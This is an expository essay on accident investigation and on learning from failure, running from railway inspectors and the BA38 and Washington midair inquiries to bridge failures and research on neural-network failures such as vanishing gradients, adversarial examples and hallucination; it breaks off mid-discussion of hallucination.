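### From railway inspectors to safety boards

In 1840 the British Parliament allowed the Board of Trade to appoint railway inspectors. The inspectors, who were army engineers, investigated accidents from the start, although they had no formal power to do so until 1871. They could publish recommendations but could not make a railway company follow them. For years they urged companies to fit brakes that would stop every carriage automatically if a train came apart, but many refused because of the cost. In June 1889 the rear half of a divided excursion train rolled down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and about 80 people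 died. Within three months, Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains.

The boiler associations of the 1850s mainly studied their own members' boilers. From 1882 the Board of Trade could inquire into boiler explosions generally. For the worst disasters, such as the Tay Bridge collapse and the Comet crashes, governments appointed a court of inquiry. A court disbands once it has reported, so it can't build up experience from one accident to the next as a permanent agency can.

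Britain's military flying corps appointed an accident inspector in 1915, and his office eventually became the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). Since 1951 most countries have followed Annex 13, a set of rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated it can send representatives. In the United States, the NTSB began work in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress passed a law in 1974 to separate the two because the board had to investigate the department's own agencies, including the FAA.

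Building failures had no equivalent. After the World Trade Center towers fell in 2001, engineers struggled to get drawings of the buildings, and scrap yards cut up much of the steel before anyone examined it. In 2002 Congress gave NIST, the government's measurement laboratory, the power to enter the site of a building failure and demand evidence. NIST does not assign fault, and its recommendations have no legal force unless the authorities that write building codes adopt them.

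### British Airways 38

On 17 January 2008 a Boeing 777 arriving from Beijing lost power in both engines less than a minute before landing at Heathrow. It hit the grass 330 metres short of the runway. All 152 people on board survived, one with a serious injury.

The AAIB heard about the accident nine minutes after it happened. Its investigators secured the flight recorders, fuel samples and fuel pipes before anyone could move or alter them, and used the recordings to establish the order of events. *Report on the accident to Boeing 777-236ER, G-YMMM, at London Heathrow Airport* (Sleight and Carter, 2010) describes how the right engine lost power seven seconds before the left. Both engines kept running, but they were getting only 5,000 to 6,000 pounds of fuel an hour. With their fuel valves fully open, they should have been getting more than 38,000.

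Investigators next look for marks that show how a part failed. A fatigue crack often leaves curved lines that spread from its starting point. An electron microscope may also show much finer lines, each left by one cycle of load. If these are half a thousandth of a millimetre apart, the crack took about 2,000 cycles to grow one millimetre. In the 777 the useful marks were fresh pits in the high-pressure fuel pumps. When a pump is short of fuel, bubbles form in the low-pressure liquid and pit the metal as they collapse against it.

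The pits meant that something had blocked the fuel before it reached these pumps. Other pumps in the tanks push fuel towards the engines, and their low-pressure warnings had not gone off, so the blockage had to be further along. A heat exchanger, a bundle of narrow tubes in which hot engine oil warms the fuel, sat between the two sets of pumps. Investigators found no obstruction, which was consistent with ice, because ice would have melted.

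The investigators also checked other explanations:

| Suspected cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fuel had turned to wax | Samples formed no wax above −57°C, and the lowest fuel temperature in flight was −34°C |
| Too much water in the fuel | Samples held 35 to 40 parts per million, about the same as in another 777 |
| Electromagnetic interference | More sensitive equipment on the aircraft had worked normally |
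| Faulty engine controls | The controls had correctly opened the fuel valves |
| Air in the fuel | In tests, air made the flow pulse in a way the recorders had not shown |

The investigators still had to show that ice could form from ordinary fuel and block the flow. Test flights were unlikely to help, because a part would have to be about 95 per cent blocked to reduce the flow as much as in the accident, and any smaller build-up would hardly affect the pressure readings.

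Boeing therefore built a test rig on the ground, with the AAIB taking part. In one series of tests, engineers injected water into cold fuel to make a "snowball" of ice crystals. As little as 25 millilitres of water could restrict the heat exchanger if it arrived all at once. But the concentration of water in the fuel in these tests was about 100 times what the certification rules specified.

Later tests explained how ordinary fuel could produce such a concentration. The engineers pumped fuel with a normal amount of water through pipes from the accident aircraft. After three hours at −12°C or −20°C, one to two millimetres of soft ice lined the pipes. At −34°C hardly any formed, because very cold crystals do not stick well. When the engineers let ice build up for six hours and then increased the flow, the ice broke loose and blocked a heat exchanger.

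A rough calculation shows how little of the water in the fuel had to stick to the pipes as ice. During eight hours of cruising, the engines used about 7,000 pounds of fuel an hour each, a total of 25 tonnes per engine. If that fuel contained 30 parts per million of undissolved water, the AAIB's upper estimate, about three-quarters of a litre passed through each engine's pipes. Only 3 per cent of that water had to stick to leave 25 millilitres in them.

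The tests did not fully reproduce the accident. Ice formed unpredictably, and in the last test, with hot oil in the heat exchanger, the flow fell only to 17,000 pounds an hour. The investigators also compared the flight with data from about 175,000 others. Among 35,000 flights with Rolls-Royce engines, only this one combined such a low fuel flow in cruise with such a high flow and low fuel temperature on approach. This fitted the idea that ice had built up for hours and come loose when the fuel flow increased.

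In November 2008, two months after the AAIB publicly named ice as the probable cause, an engine of the same type lost power on another 777 flying from Shanghai to Atlanta. This provided an independent check on the AAIB's explanation. The fuel restriction lasted 23 minutes and cleared after the crew reduced the engine to idle. Reducing the fuel flow had also cleared the ice in the test rig, because with less cold fuel passing through the heat exchanger, the hot oil could melt it. Almost any pilot would respond to a loss of power by pushing the throttles forward, but that keeps the ice in place.

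Engineers had studied ice in jet fuel since the early 1950s. After it caused a B-52 bomber to crash in 1958, air forces began adding a kind of antifreeze to their fuel, while large airliners relied on heat exchangers to prevent icing. The certification rule required a fuel system to keep working with a set amount of water in the fuel at the worst temperature for icing. It did not cover ice that collected for hours and then arrived in one lump, which, it turned out, could block the flow at the heat exchanger.

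The AAIB published its final report in February 2010 with 18 recommendations, and Rolls-Royce redesigned the heat exchanger. The investigation had established a new mechanism that could affect other aircraft, but it had not produced a law that engineers could use to calculate when the ice would break loose. About 0.3 per cent of flights had shared the main features of the Atlanta flight, and Sleight and Carter could not fully explain why those aircraft had no trouble.

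### From one accident to many

Investigators trying to prevent the next crash have to ask which other aircraft have the same weakness, while a court deciding who should pay can stop once it knows what went wrong with one aircraft. British regulations say the sole purpose of an Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, lawyers cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. These rules give witnesses less reason to hide mistakes, although prosecutors can still bring charges.

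Investigators also need to be independent of the people whose decisions they examine. William Yolland was not independent when he sat on the Tay Bridge court of inquiry, because he had advised the bridge's designer about wind. But complete independence is impractical when only the manufacturer has the right equipment. The AAIB relied on Boeing's fuel rig and on engine tests by Rolls-Royce, though both companies had a stake in the result. One safeguard was to publish the tests' limitations, such as the unnatural way the engineers had added the water, so that outsiders could judge the evidence.

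Flight recorders let investigators compare an accident with ordinary flights. The Comet investigators had no recorders and relied on wreckage and a tank test. In 1954 David Warren, an Australian scientist who had taken part in discussions of the Comet crashes, proposed a device to record cockpit speech and instrument readings. Recorded data later let the 777 investigators check thousands of flights on which nothing had gone wrong. The debate before the Challenger launch did not include a comparison of this kind.

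Near misses can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, if people report them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines.

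The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names before sharing what they learn, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. The reports help uncover hazards but are a poor measure of how common they are, because nobody knows how many similar events go unreported.

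Even a large number of recorded near misses may not lead to action. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. In its preliminary report, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner there came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

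The helicopter route allowed at most 75 feet of vertical separation from aircraft landing on one runway. AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) reports that the FAA did not move the route after a very similar near miss in 2013. Controllers had also raised concerns. According to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*, employees told investigators that managers discouraged some reports for making the facility "look bad".

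### Lawsuits, secrecy and the single cause

Lawsuits can fund careful engineering work, because each side hires experts to find weaknesses in the other's case. Much of forensic engineering, the investigation of failures for legal or insurance purposes, is done this way. But a settlement can end an investigation before anyone knows what happened. In 1987, the L'Ambiance Plaza apartment building in Bridgeport, Connecticut, collapsed during construction, killing 28 workers. A quick settlement compensated the families and stopped most of the private investigations, and engineers still disagree about where the failure began.

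Legal powers also do not guarantee that investigators get everything they need. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told senators that the FAA had denied the board access to some reports on the Washington collision. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* quotes her as saying that many people were afraid to talk and that some suffered retaliation after their employers had promised there would be none.

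Investigators face pressure to name a single cause, because one cause is easier to report and to blame. American law requires the NTSB to determine the "probable cause" of an accident. But most accidents have several causes, if a cause is something without which the accident would not have happened. The 777 would probably have reached the runway if ice had not collected, if it had not come loose all at once, or if the heat exchanger had coped with it.

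After the Washington collision, the government's response to a lawsuit by victims' families focused on errors by the helicopter crew and the controllers. The causes the NTSB named included the position of the helicopter route, the FAA's failure to review it, the controllers' workload, and the Army's failure to warn pilots about inaccurate altitude readings. The crew's mistakes are consistent with this explanation, but replacing the crew would have left the next one with the same 75 feet of vertical separation from landing planes.

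### Recommendations after the Washington collision

The FAA dealt with the immediate danger quickly. Its *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* shows that it restricted helicopters near the airport in January 2025 and, in February, temporarily stopped relying on pilots there to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart by sight. The NTSB finished its investigation a year later and made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Many of the recommendations applied to the whole country.

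The FAA's first responses appeared in May 2026. The agency told The Air Current, an aviation news service, that it had fully addressed seven recommendations and planned to address more than half by the end of 2027. In September the NTSB classified 11 of the 33 responses as unacceptable. The board uses this label when an agency disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The other 22 responses may therefore still involve unfinished work.

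The main dispute was over ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. American rules already required most aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B Out, which transmits the broadcasts. Since 2008, the NTSB had recommended that they also carry ADS-B In, which receives the broadcasts and can warn pilots of nearby traffic. Homendy said ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

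The FAA had earlier told the NTSB that it would not pursue any additional ADS-B requirements. In May 2026 it wrote that it "will initiate rulemaking to address equipage", but in September the NTSB said the agency had not indicated whether it intended to require ADS-B In. Both statements can be true, because the FAA can commit to writing a rule on equipment without saying what the rule will require.

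An agency can have good reason not to adopt a recommendation. The NTSB can recommend whatever it believes would prevent an accident, while the FAA normally has to weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule and consult the people who would pay for it. These requirements help explain a delay of a few years, but they are a weaker explanation for eighteen years of disagreement over the same kind of equipment.

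Congress had trouble agreeing too. In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed a bill to require ADS-B In, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House after the Pentagon withdrew its support. The House passed a different bill in April 2026. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* reports that leaders of the two chambers agreed in principle on ADS-B In that November. They had still not settled the provisions for military aircraft when the Army postponed resuming training flights near the airport, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*.

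## Why a failure might teach more than a success

The FAA did not move the helicopter route despite years of near misses around Washington, but it restricted helicopters there within days of the 2025 collision. People clearly react more strongly to a failure than to a success, but that does not mean they get more information from it. Philosophers and engineers have argued that failures do provide more information. Tests of whether people and organizations actually learn more from failures have had mixed results.

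### A design as a hypothesis

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that observations can refute a general law but never prove one. A single black swan shows that "all swans are white" is false, however many white swans people have seen. Henry Petroski, an American civil engineer, applied this idea to engineering in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985). He treated each design as a hypothesis that the structure will work, which a collapse refutes but years of good service do not prove.

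A structure can stand even if its designer's theory is wrong, because the safety factor hides the error. Galileo's formula overestimated the strength of a beam by a factor of two or three. A builder who used it with a safety factor of five would have had an actual factor of about 1.7 to 2.5. His beams would have held, giving him no reason to doubt the formula.

The same asymmetry appears in probabilities. Suppose a sound design fails once in 1,000 uses and a flawed one fails once in 10. A single failure is then evidence for a flaw by

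(1/10) ÷ (1/1,000) = 100 to 1.

A single success is evidence for soundness by only

(999/1,000) ÷ (9/10) = 1.11 to 1.

Under Bayes' rule, an engineer multiplies the earlier odds that a design is flawed by the ratio of the result's probability in a flawed design to its probability in a sound one. If this ratio is about 100 for a failure and 0.9 for a success, an engineer who gave the design a 1 per cent chance of being flawed should raise that to about 50 per cent after one failure, but lower it only to about 0.9 per cent after one success. It would take about 44 successes to cancel one failure.

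This result depends on failures being rare. Suppose a sound design for an early rocket fails half the time and a flawed one fails nine times in ten. A failure multiplies the odds that the design is flawed by only 1.8, while a success multiplies the odds that it is sound by 5. The more surprising outcome is more informative, and in a mature technology that is usually a failure.

Even a very informative failure does not show which assumption was wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists always need several assumptions to make a prediction, so a wrong prediction shows only that at least one of them is false. The first Comet crash, for example, led engineers to guard mainly against fire, which did not prevent the second crash. The 100-to-1 ratio compares a sound design with a flawed one, so investigators still need wreckage, records and experiments to tell one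 flaw from another.

### Epistemic accidents

An assumption can be false even if it is reasonable and engineers may have tested it carefully. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) calls an accident that results from such an assumption an "epistemic accident". Its example is Aloha 243, the Boeing 737 that lost part of its cabin roof in 1988.

Boeing had tested the assumptions that failed. It designed the fuselage to survive a 40-inch tear and expected a broken engine blade to cause the worst damage, so its engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section. The skin tore open safely, as they had predicted. They also pressurized half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design goal, without producing major cracks.

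But the test fuselage was new, had properly glued joints and stood in a dry laboratory, whereas the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had defective joints and flew in warm, salty air. The engineers had treated the number of pressure cycles as the main cause of fatigue, so they left out the conditions that made many small cracks join up. A more realistic test would have needed many aircraft and taken decades.

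Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with Perrow's normal accidents, in which small, familiar faults combine by chance. The same combination is unlikely to happen twice, and each fault teaches engineers little. But a false belief about metal affects every aircraft whose design relies on it, so an epistemic accident is likely to happen again until engineers correct the belief. They can use what they learn to protect the other aircraft.

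He argues that such accidents must exist, because even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain and some accidents come from false beliefs. This shows that no test is guaranteed to find every error, though a generous safety margin or a lucky inspection might still have prevented any particular accident.

Aloha 243 is also a doubtful example, because engineers already knew about part of the danger. Downer says his argument does not depend on the case. The Comet may fit his definition better, since de Havilland's fatigue test had given the company good reason to trust the cabin.

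If the argument is right, engineers should expect more of these accidents when they use new materials or new kinds of design. Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that tests and models alone could not make airliners as reliable as they are. In his earlier paper, he attributes much of that reliability to past accidents and slowly changing designs. Manufacturers hesitated to replace aluminium with composites, for example, partly because they would lose decades of experience with how aluminium fails.

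### A major bridge failure every thirty years

In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that major bridge failures seemed to come about thirty years apart. The pattern uses five dates:

| Failure | Type of bridge | Years since the previous failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | trussed cast-iron girder | – |
| Tay, 1879 | girders on tall iron towers | 32 |
| Quebec, 1907 | cantilever | 28 |
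| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | suspension | 33 |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | box girder | 30 |

They attributed the thirty-year interval between failures to how engineers treat a new type of bridge. The first designers are cautious and leave large margins. When these bridges succeed, later designers make them longer, lighter or cheaper, until an effect that was once too small to matter makes one collapse. Thirty years is also roughly a professional generation, so the engineers who remembered the original assumptions may have retired by then.

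The explanation fits Tacoma well, since wind hardly affected the heavier bridges that Moisseiff's generation had learned from. It also shows how a success can mislead, because each one supports only the design that was built. A designer who makes the next span longer is testing a new hypothesis.

The thirty-year interval rests on only four gaps, and Sibly and Walker could choose from many failures. Their five dates all fall within two years of marks set 31 years apart, starting in 1847. Suppose that notable bridge failures happen at random, on average once every five years. The chance of at least one in a given five-year window is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 per cent. The chance of at least one in each of the windows around the four later marks is 0.63⁴, or about 16 per cent. That chance would be higher if someone looking for a pattern could also choose the starting date and the interval.

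The list leaves out some failures, such as the Münchenstein bridge collapse of 1891. Petroski extended the pattern and suggested that a cable-stayed bridge might fail around 2000. The best-known bridge problem that year was the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge, a pedestrian suspension bridge, which did not collapse.

### The Millennium Bridge

A failure can show that an assumption is wrong without killing anyone. In 1975 a worker looking for air leaks at an American nuclear plant held a candle inside a wall and started a fire. According to *The Epistemic Value of Cautionary Tales*, the fire nearly melted the reactor core, and the industry spent the next ten years redesigning and rebuilding its plants to prevent and limit fires.

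The Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and began to sway from side to side under the crowd. The middle span swayed by up to about 7 cm each way, and the owners closed the bridge two days later. The designers had allowed for the vertical force of footsteps. They had expected the much smaller sideways forces to largely cancel out, because some people push left while others push right.

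Engineers from Arup, the firm that had designed the structure, could test the bridge because it was still standing. They sent growing numbers of people across one span. Up to about 160 walkers had little effect, but with a few more the sway grew quickly. The engineers found that each walker, on average, pushed the deck in the direction it was already moving, with a force proportional to its speed. Walkers therefore acted as negative damping, as the wind had at Tacoma. The sway grows when the number of walkers exceeds

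*N* = 8πζ*fM*/*k*,

where ζ is the damping ratio, *f* the frequency of the sway, *M* the mass that takes part in it and *k* the sideways force per walker for each unit of speed. The limit is proportional to the damping, so Arup added dozens of dampers. The bridge reopened in February 2002.

The usual explanation was that walkers had fallen into step with the bridge. If the deck sways slightly, people match their steps to it to keep their balance, and their pushes add up. Yozo Fujino and colleagues had published a description of this on a crowded Japanese footbridge in 1993, before the London bridge opened, but British design rules did not cover it.

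In 2021 the mathematician Igor Belykh and colleagues published an explanation of how a crowd can make a bridge sway without walking in step. When the deck moves sideways, people change where they place their next step to avoid falling over, which also changes their sideways push on the deck. Averaged over many people walking at different paces, part of that push acts in the direction of the deck's motion and adds energy to it. People may then fall into step because the bridge is already swaying. John Macdonald, one of Belykh's co-authors, had earlier taken measurements while crowds swayed the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, and found no sign that they were in step.

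Arup's formula needs only the measured value of *k*, so it works with either explanation, and the engineers repaired the bridge nineteen years before the newer one appeared. Knowing why people push the deck still helps an engineer judge whether *k* will be the same on a bridge with a different frequency.

### Selected cases and overlooked successes

Failures that led to famous theories are easy to remember, but most failures led to none. Theory can also develop without a famous failure, as it did for reinforced concrete within twenty years. These points are a good objection to claims about how often failures produce theory, but they do not affect the argument that a rare failure can be strong evidence.

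The causes of a failure also look clearer afterwards. In 1975 experiments, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had ended thought that outcome had been more predictable than people who did not know. An accident report can make a confused situation look like a series of obvious warnings. Investigators can partly correct for this by checking how often the same warnings appeared when nothing went wrong, as the AAIB did after the Heathrow accident.

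Sometimes the theory existed before the failure, as Griffith's did before the Liberty ships broke and Taylor and Browne's did before the Electra crashed. Such a failure did not produce the theory, but it can still show engineers that the theory applies to their own work.

The most serious objection is that engineers also learn from success. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer, gives many examples in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In one, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested a large set of model propellers at Stanford between 1916 and 1926, varying the shape systematically. No adequate theory existed, but designers could use the measurements to choose a propeller for a new aircraft.

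The Bayesian example leaves out this kind of learning because it records only whether a design failed. A success provides more information when instruments also record how the design behaved. Titan, for example, returned safely from its 80th dive, but its strain gauges had recorded a change in the hull.

In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that if something goes wrong in an organization once in 10,000 times, investigators who study only that event ignore the 9,999 times when people adjusted to problems and got it right. But investigators who study only successes can't tell which adjustments mattered. The Challenger engineers needed data from flights both with and without O-ring damage.

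### Rocket launches and liver transplants

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used a statistical model to estimate how an organization's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next rocket launch would fail. They studied more than 4,600 attempts to reach orbit from 1957 to 2004, by organizations in nine countries. Of these, 426 failed, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business.

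Madsen and Desai found that failures improved later performance and that successes did little to improve it. After a year, organizations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates continued, 79 per cent and 12 per cent would remain after two years. Madsen and Desai acknowledged that organizations in other industries might learn from success, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

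The type of model they used can show learning where there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates this with randomly generated outcomes. The model counts the successes and failures before each attempt. Between two failures, the count of past failures stays the same while the count of successes rises, and the run always ends in a failure. The model's estimates therefore imply that successes make failure more likely. Because the real risk is constant, the estimates offset this by implying that past failures make it less likely.

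The same paper applies the model to American liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. Hospitals appeared to learn from their failures, but the apparent effect was twice as strong when a computer assigned the deaths at random. In a simpler test on more than 111,000 transplants, the risk for a hospital's next patient rose from about 1.2 per cent to 1.9 per cent after a death, although the estimate was imprecise.

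This test would miss a hospital that took months to change its methods. A difficult period could also have raised the risk for both patients. The researchers did not reanalyse the rocket launches, and Madsen and Desai's model included other variables that may have reduced the error. Madsen and Desai's result could still be right, but it is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* cites a 2013 study in which Staats and Gino found that heart surgeons improved after their own successes and did worse after their own failures. This result is harder to dismiss as a product of the statistical error, which normally pushes results the other way.

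### When people are told they are wrong

Psychologists can control how much information an outcome gives people, which nobody can do with rocket launches. *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), by Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach, describes five studies with 1,674 participants. Each question had only two possible answers, so "wrong" gave participants the same information as "right". Participants then took a test on the same material.

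In a version of the experiment described by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, telemarketers told that their answers were right later got 62 per cent of the questions correct. Those told that their answers were wrong got 48 per cent, about what they would have got by guessing. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that failure hurts people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention. Participants learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes.

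Part of the effect may come from the scoring. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out that people who learn nothing may simply repeat their first guess, which the test marks as correct in the success group and incorrect in the failure group. Suppose 40 per cent of each group learn the answer, and 70 per cent of the others repeat their guess. The success group then scores 82 per cent and the failure group 58 per cent, although both learned equally. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach replied that this does not explain their original results. Fishbach's later review, *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (2026), lists consistency as one of two obstacles in the task, along with the wish to avoid bad news.

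Other researchers have repeated the result but found that it depends on the conditions. *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (Keith, Horvath and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 520 participants in all. When participants earned money for correct answers on the test, those who had failed earlier did much worse. When they started with the same money and lost some for each wrong answer, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Showing people the correct answer also reduced the gap, though the evidence for this was weaker.

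*Learning from failure* (2024) reports six more experiments, with 1,306 participants. In most of them, participants again learned less from failure than from success, but this difference disappeared when they received a short explanation of the underlying rule. In some conditions, those who had failed then learned new material better than those who had succeeded. Fishbach also concludes that people learn more by trying and failing than by reading questions with their answers.

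People expect success to follow failure more often than it does. *Success follows failure less often than expected, study finds* (2024) describes 11 experiments with more than 1,800 participants. In one, participants greatly overestimated how many nurses, lawyers and teachers pass a licensing exam after failing it.

An accident inquiry provides some of the conditions that helped people learn from failure in the experiments. Most engineers who read its report are studying someone else's failure, and the report is meant to explain what went wrong. But the psychologists already knew the right answers to their questions. After the Tacoma bridge fell, engineers had to work out the cause themselves, and they still disagree about what started the twisting.

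## Failures of neural networks that led to explanations, 1991 to 2026

A failed neural network is easier to study than a fallen bridge because researchers can copy the network, run it again and change one part at a time, though they still have to work out what the parts do.

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, often billions, called weights. To train it, a program feeds in an example, measures the error in the output, and works backwards through the calculation to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error. These effects form the gradient. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with more examples. Nobody writes the rules the network ends up following. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network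 further on a smaller set of examples.

### Vanishing gradients

By the early 1990s, experiments had shown that networks with many layers were hard to train. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward, were also hard to train. *Understanding LSTM* (2019), a tutorial, reports that standard recurrent networks cannot connect events more than 5 to 10 steps apart. One possible explanation was that training got stuck at a poor set of weights that no small change could improve.

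Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, found a more specific reason in 1991 by following the error backwards. Take a network with a single unit, whose state at step *t* is

*h*ₜ = *f*(*wh*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the new input, *w* is a weight, and *f* squeezes the result into a fixed range. Each step multiplies the effect of an earlier change by *w* times the slope of *f*. Over 100 steps, the effect is therefore a product of 100 such factors. If each factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and the gradient contains almost no information about the early inputs. If each is 1.1, the product is about 14,000, and the weights swing wildly. The function *f* that researchers commonly used had a slope of at most a quarter, so small factors were common. *Towards Non-saturating Recurrent Units for Modelling Long-term Dependencies* (2019) explains that programmers can limit exploding gradients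 by capping them, but that vanishing ones are harder to prevent.

Hochreiter and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, based their remedy on this analysis. In 1997 they published long short-term memory (LSTM), a network with a memory cell that it updates by addition:

*c*ₜ = *c*ₜ₋₁ + new information.

Along this path each factor is exactly one, so the product stays at one however long the sequence is. Their network learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. This was a good test of the explanation, because they had changed the factor Hochreiter blamed and the failure went away. Schmidhuber tells the story in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). He is not neutral about who deserves credit, but Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a similar analysis in 1994.

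Deep networks can fail even when their gradients do not vanish. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a 56-layer image network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one, although its gradients were a normal size. They solved the problem by adding each block's input to its output. People often describe this as a remedy for vanishing gradients because it resembles the addition in LSTM.

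### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They calculated which pixel changes would increase the network's error most. The same changes could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one set of weights.

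Some researchers blamed the irregular, highly non-linear way networks respond to their inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, argued the opposite: even a simple linear calculation has this weakness if it has enough inputs. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds the results. An attacker changes every input by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The total then changes by

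ε*nm*,

where *m* is the average size of the weights. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 inputs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each weight has a size of 0.01, and each input changes by 1/255, the total shifts by about 5.9. With random signs the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be only 0.015. The argument therefore explains why a calculated change does harm when random noise of the same size does not.

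The linear explanation also gave researchers a quick way to make adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the explanation as generally accepted. But real networks are linear only in patches. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) mapped these patches and found that a picture and its adversarial version lay in different ones. It also found more boundaries between patches in the adversarial direction than in a random direction. The quick method still worked, even though its assumption of linearity was false for these networks.

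Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proposed a geometric explanation in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They proved that, for a simple artificial dataset with many dimensions, a network's error rate limits the average distance from an input to the nearest misclassified one, whatever the network's design. They left applying the explanation to real pictures for later work.

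Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the tiny changes were meaningless. They took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes and altered each one so that a trained network put it in a chosen class. They then labelled each photograph with its chosen class, so that a dog altered to be classified as a cat was labelled "cat", which looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these photographs and labels and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

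| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with the new label chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with the same new label for every picture in a class | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent. If the changes had been meaningless, the network in the last row should have scored even lower, because the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong class. It had apparently learned from faint patterns that people cannot see but that do help distinguish cats from dogs. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because a tiny change can reverse them.

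This explains why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs learn similar patterns. It also led to the prediction that designs that learned most from the altered pictures would be most easily fooled by examples made for the original network. This was true of the five designs compared.

They did not claim to have found the only cause. Preetum Nakkiran had made adversarial examples that contained no useful pattern, and other networks could not learn from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions how useful the faint patterns are, since truly useful patterns should help with other kinds of training. Theorists are still working on the problem, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer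 from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers make adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. This makes networks harder to fool but not immune. Goodfellow's group was already using it in 2014, so it did not come from the 2019 explanation. The 2019 work helps explain why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, since the training stops the network from using patterns that helped it classify them.

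### Confident false answers

Language models often produce false statements that sound certain, an error known as hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations would occur even without the two causes commonly blamed for them, mistakes in the training text and predicting one word at a time. When they asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

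They compared producing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. A language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* is the number of valid answers and *E* the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and real frequencies, which the first stage of training normally keeps small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so *V*/*E* is small too. A model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones must therefore also produce false ones.

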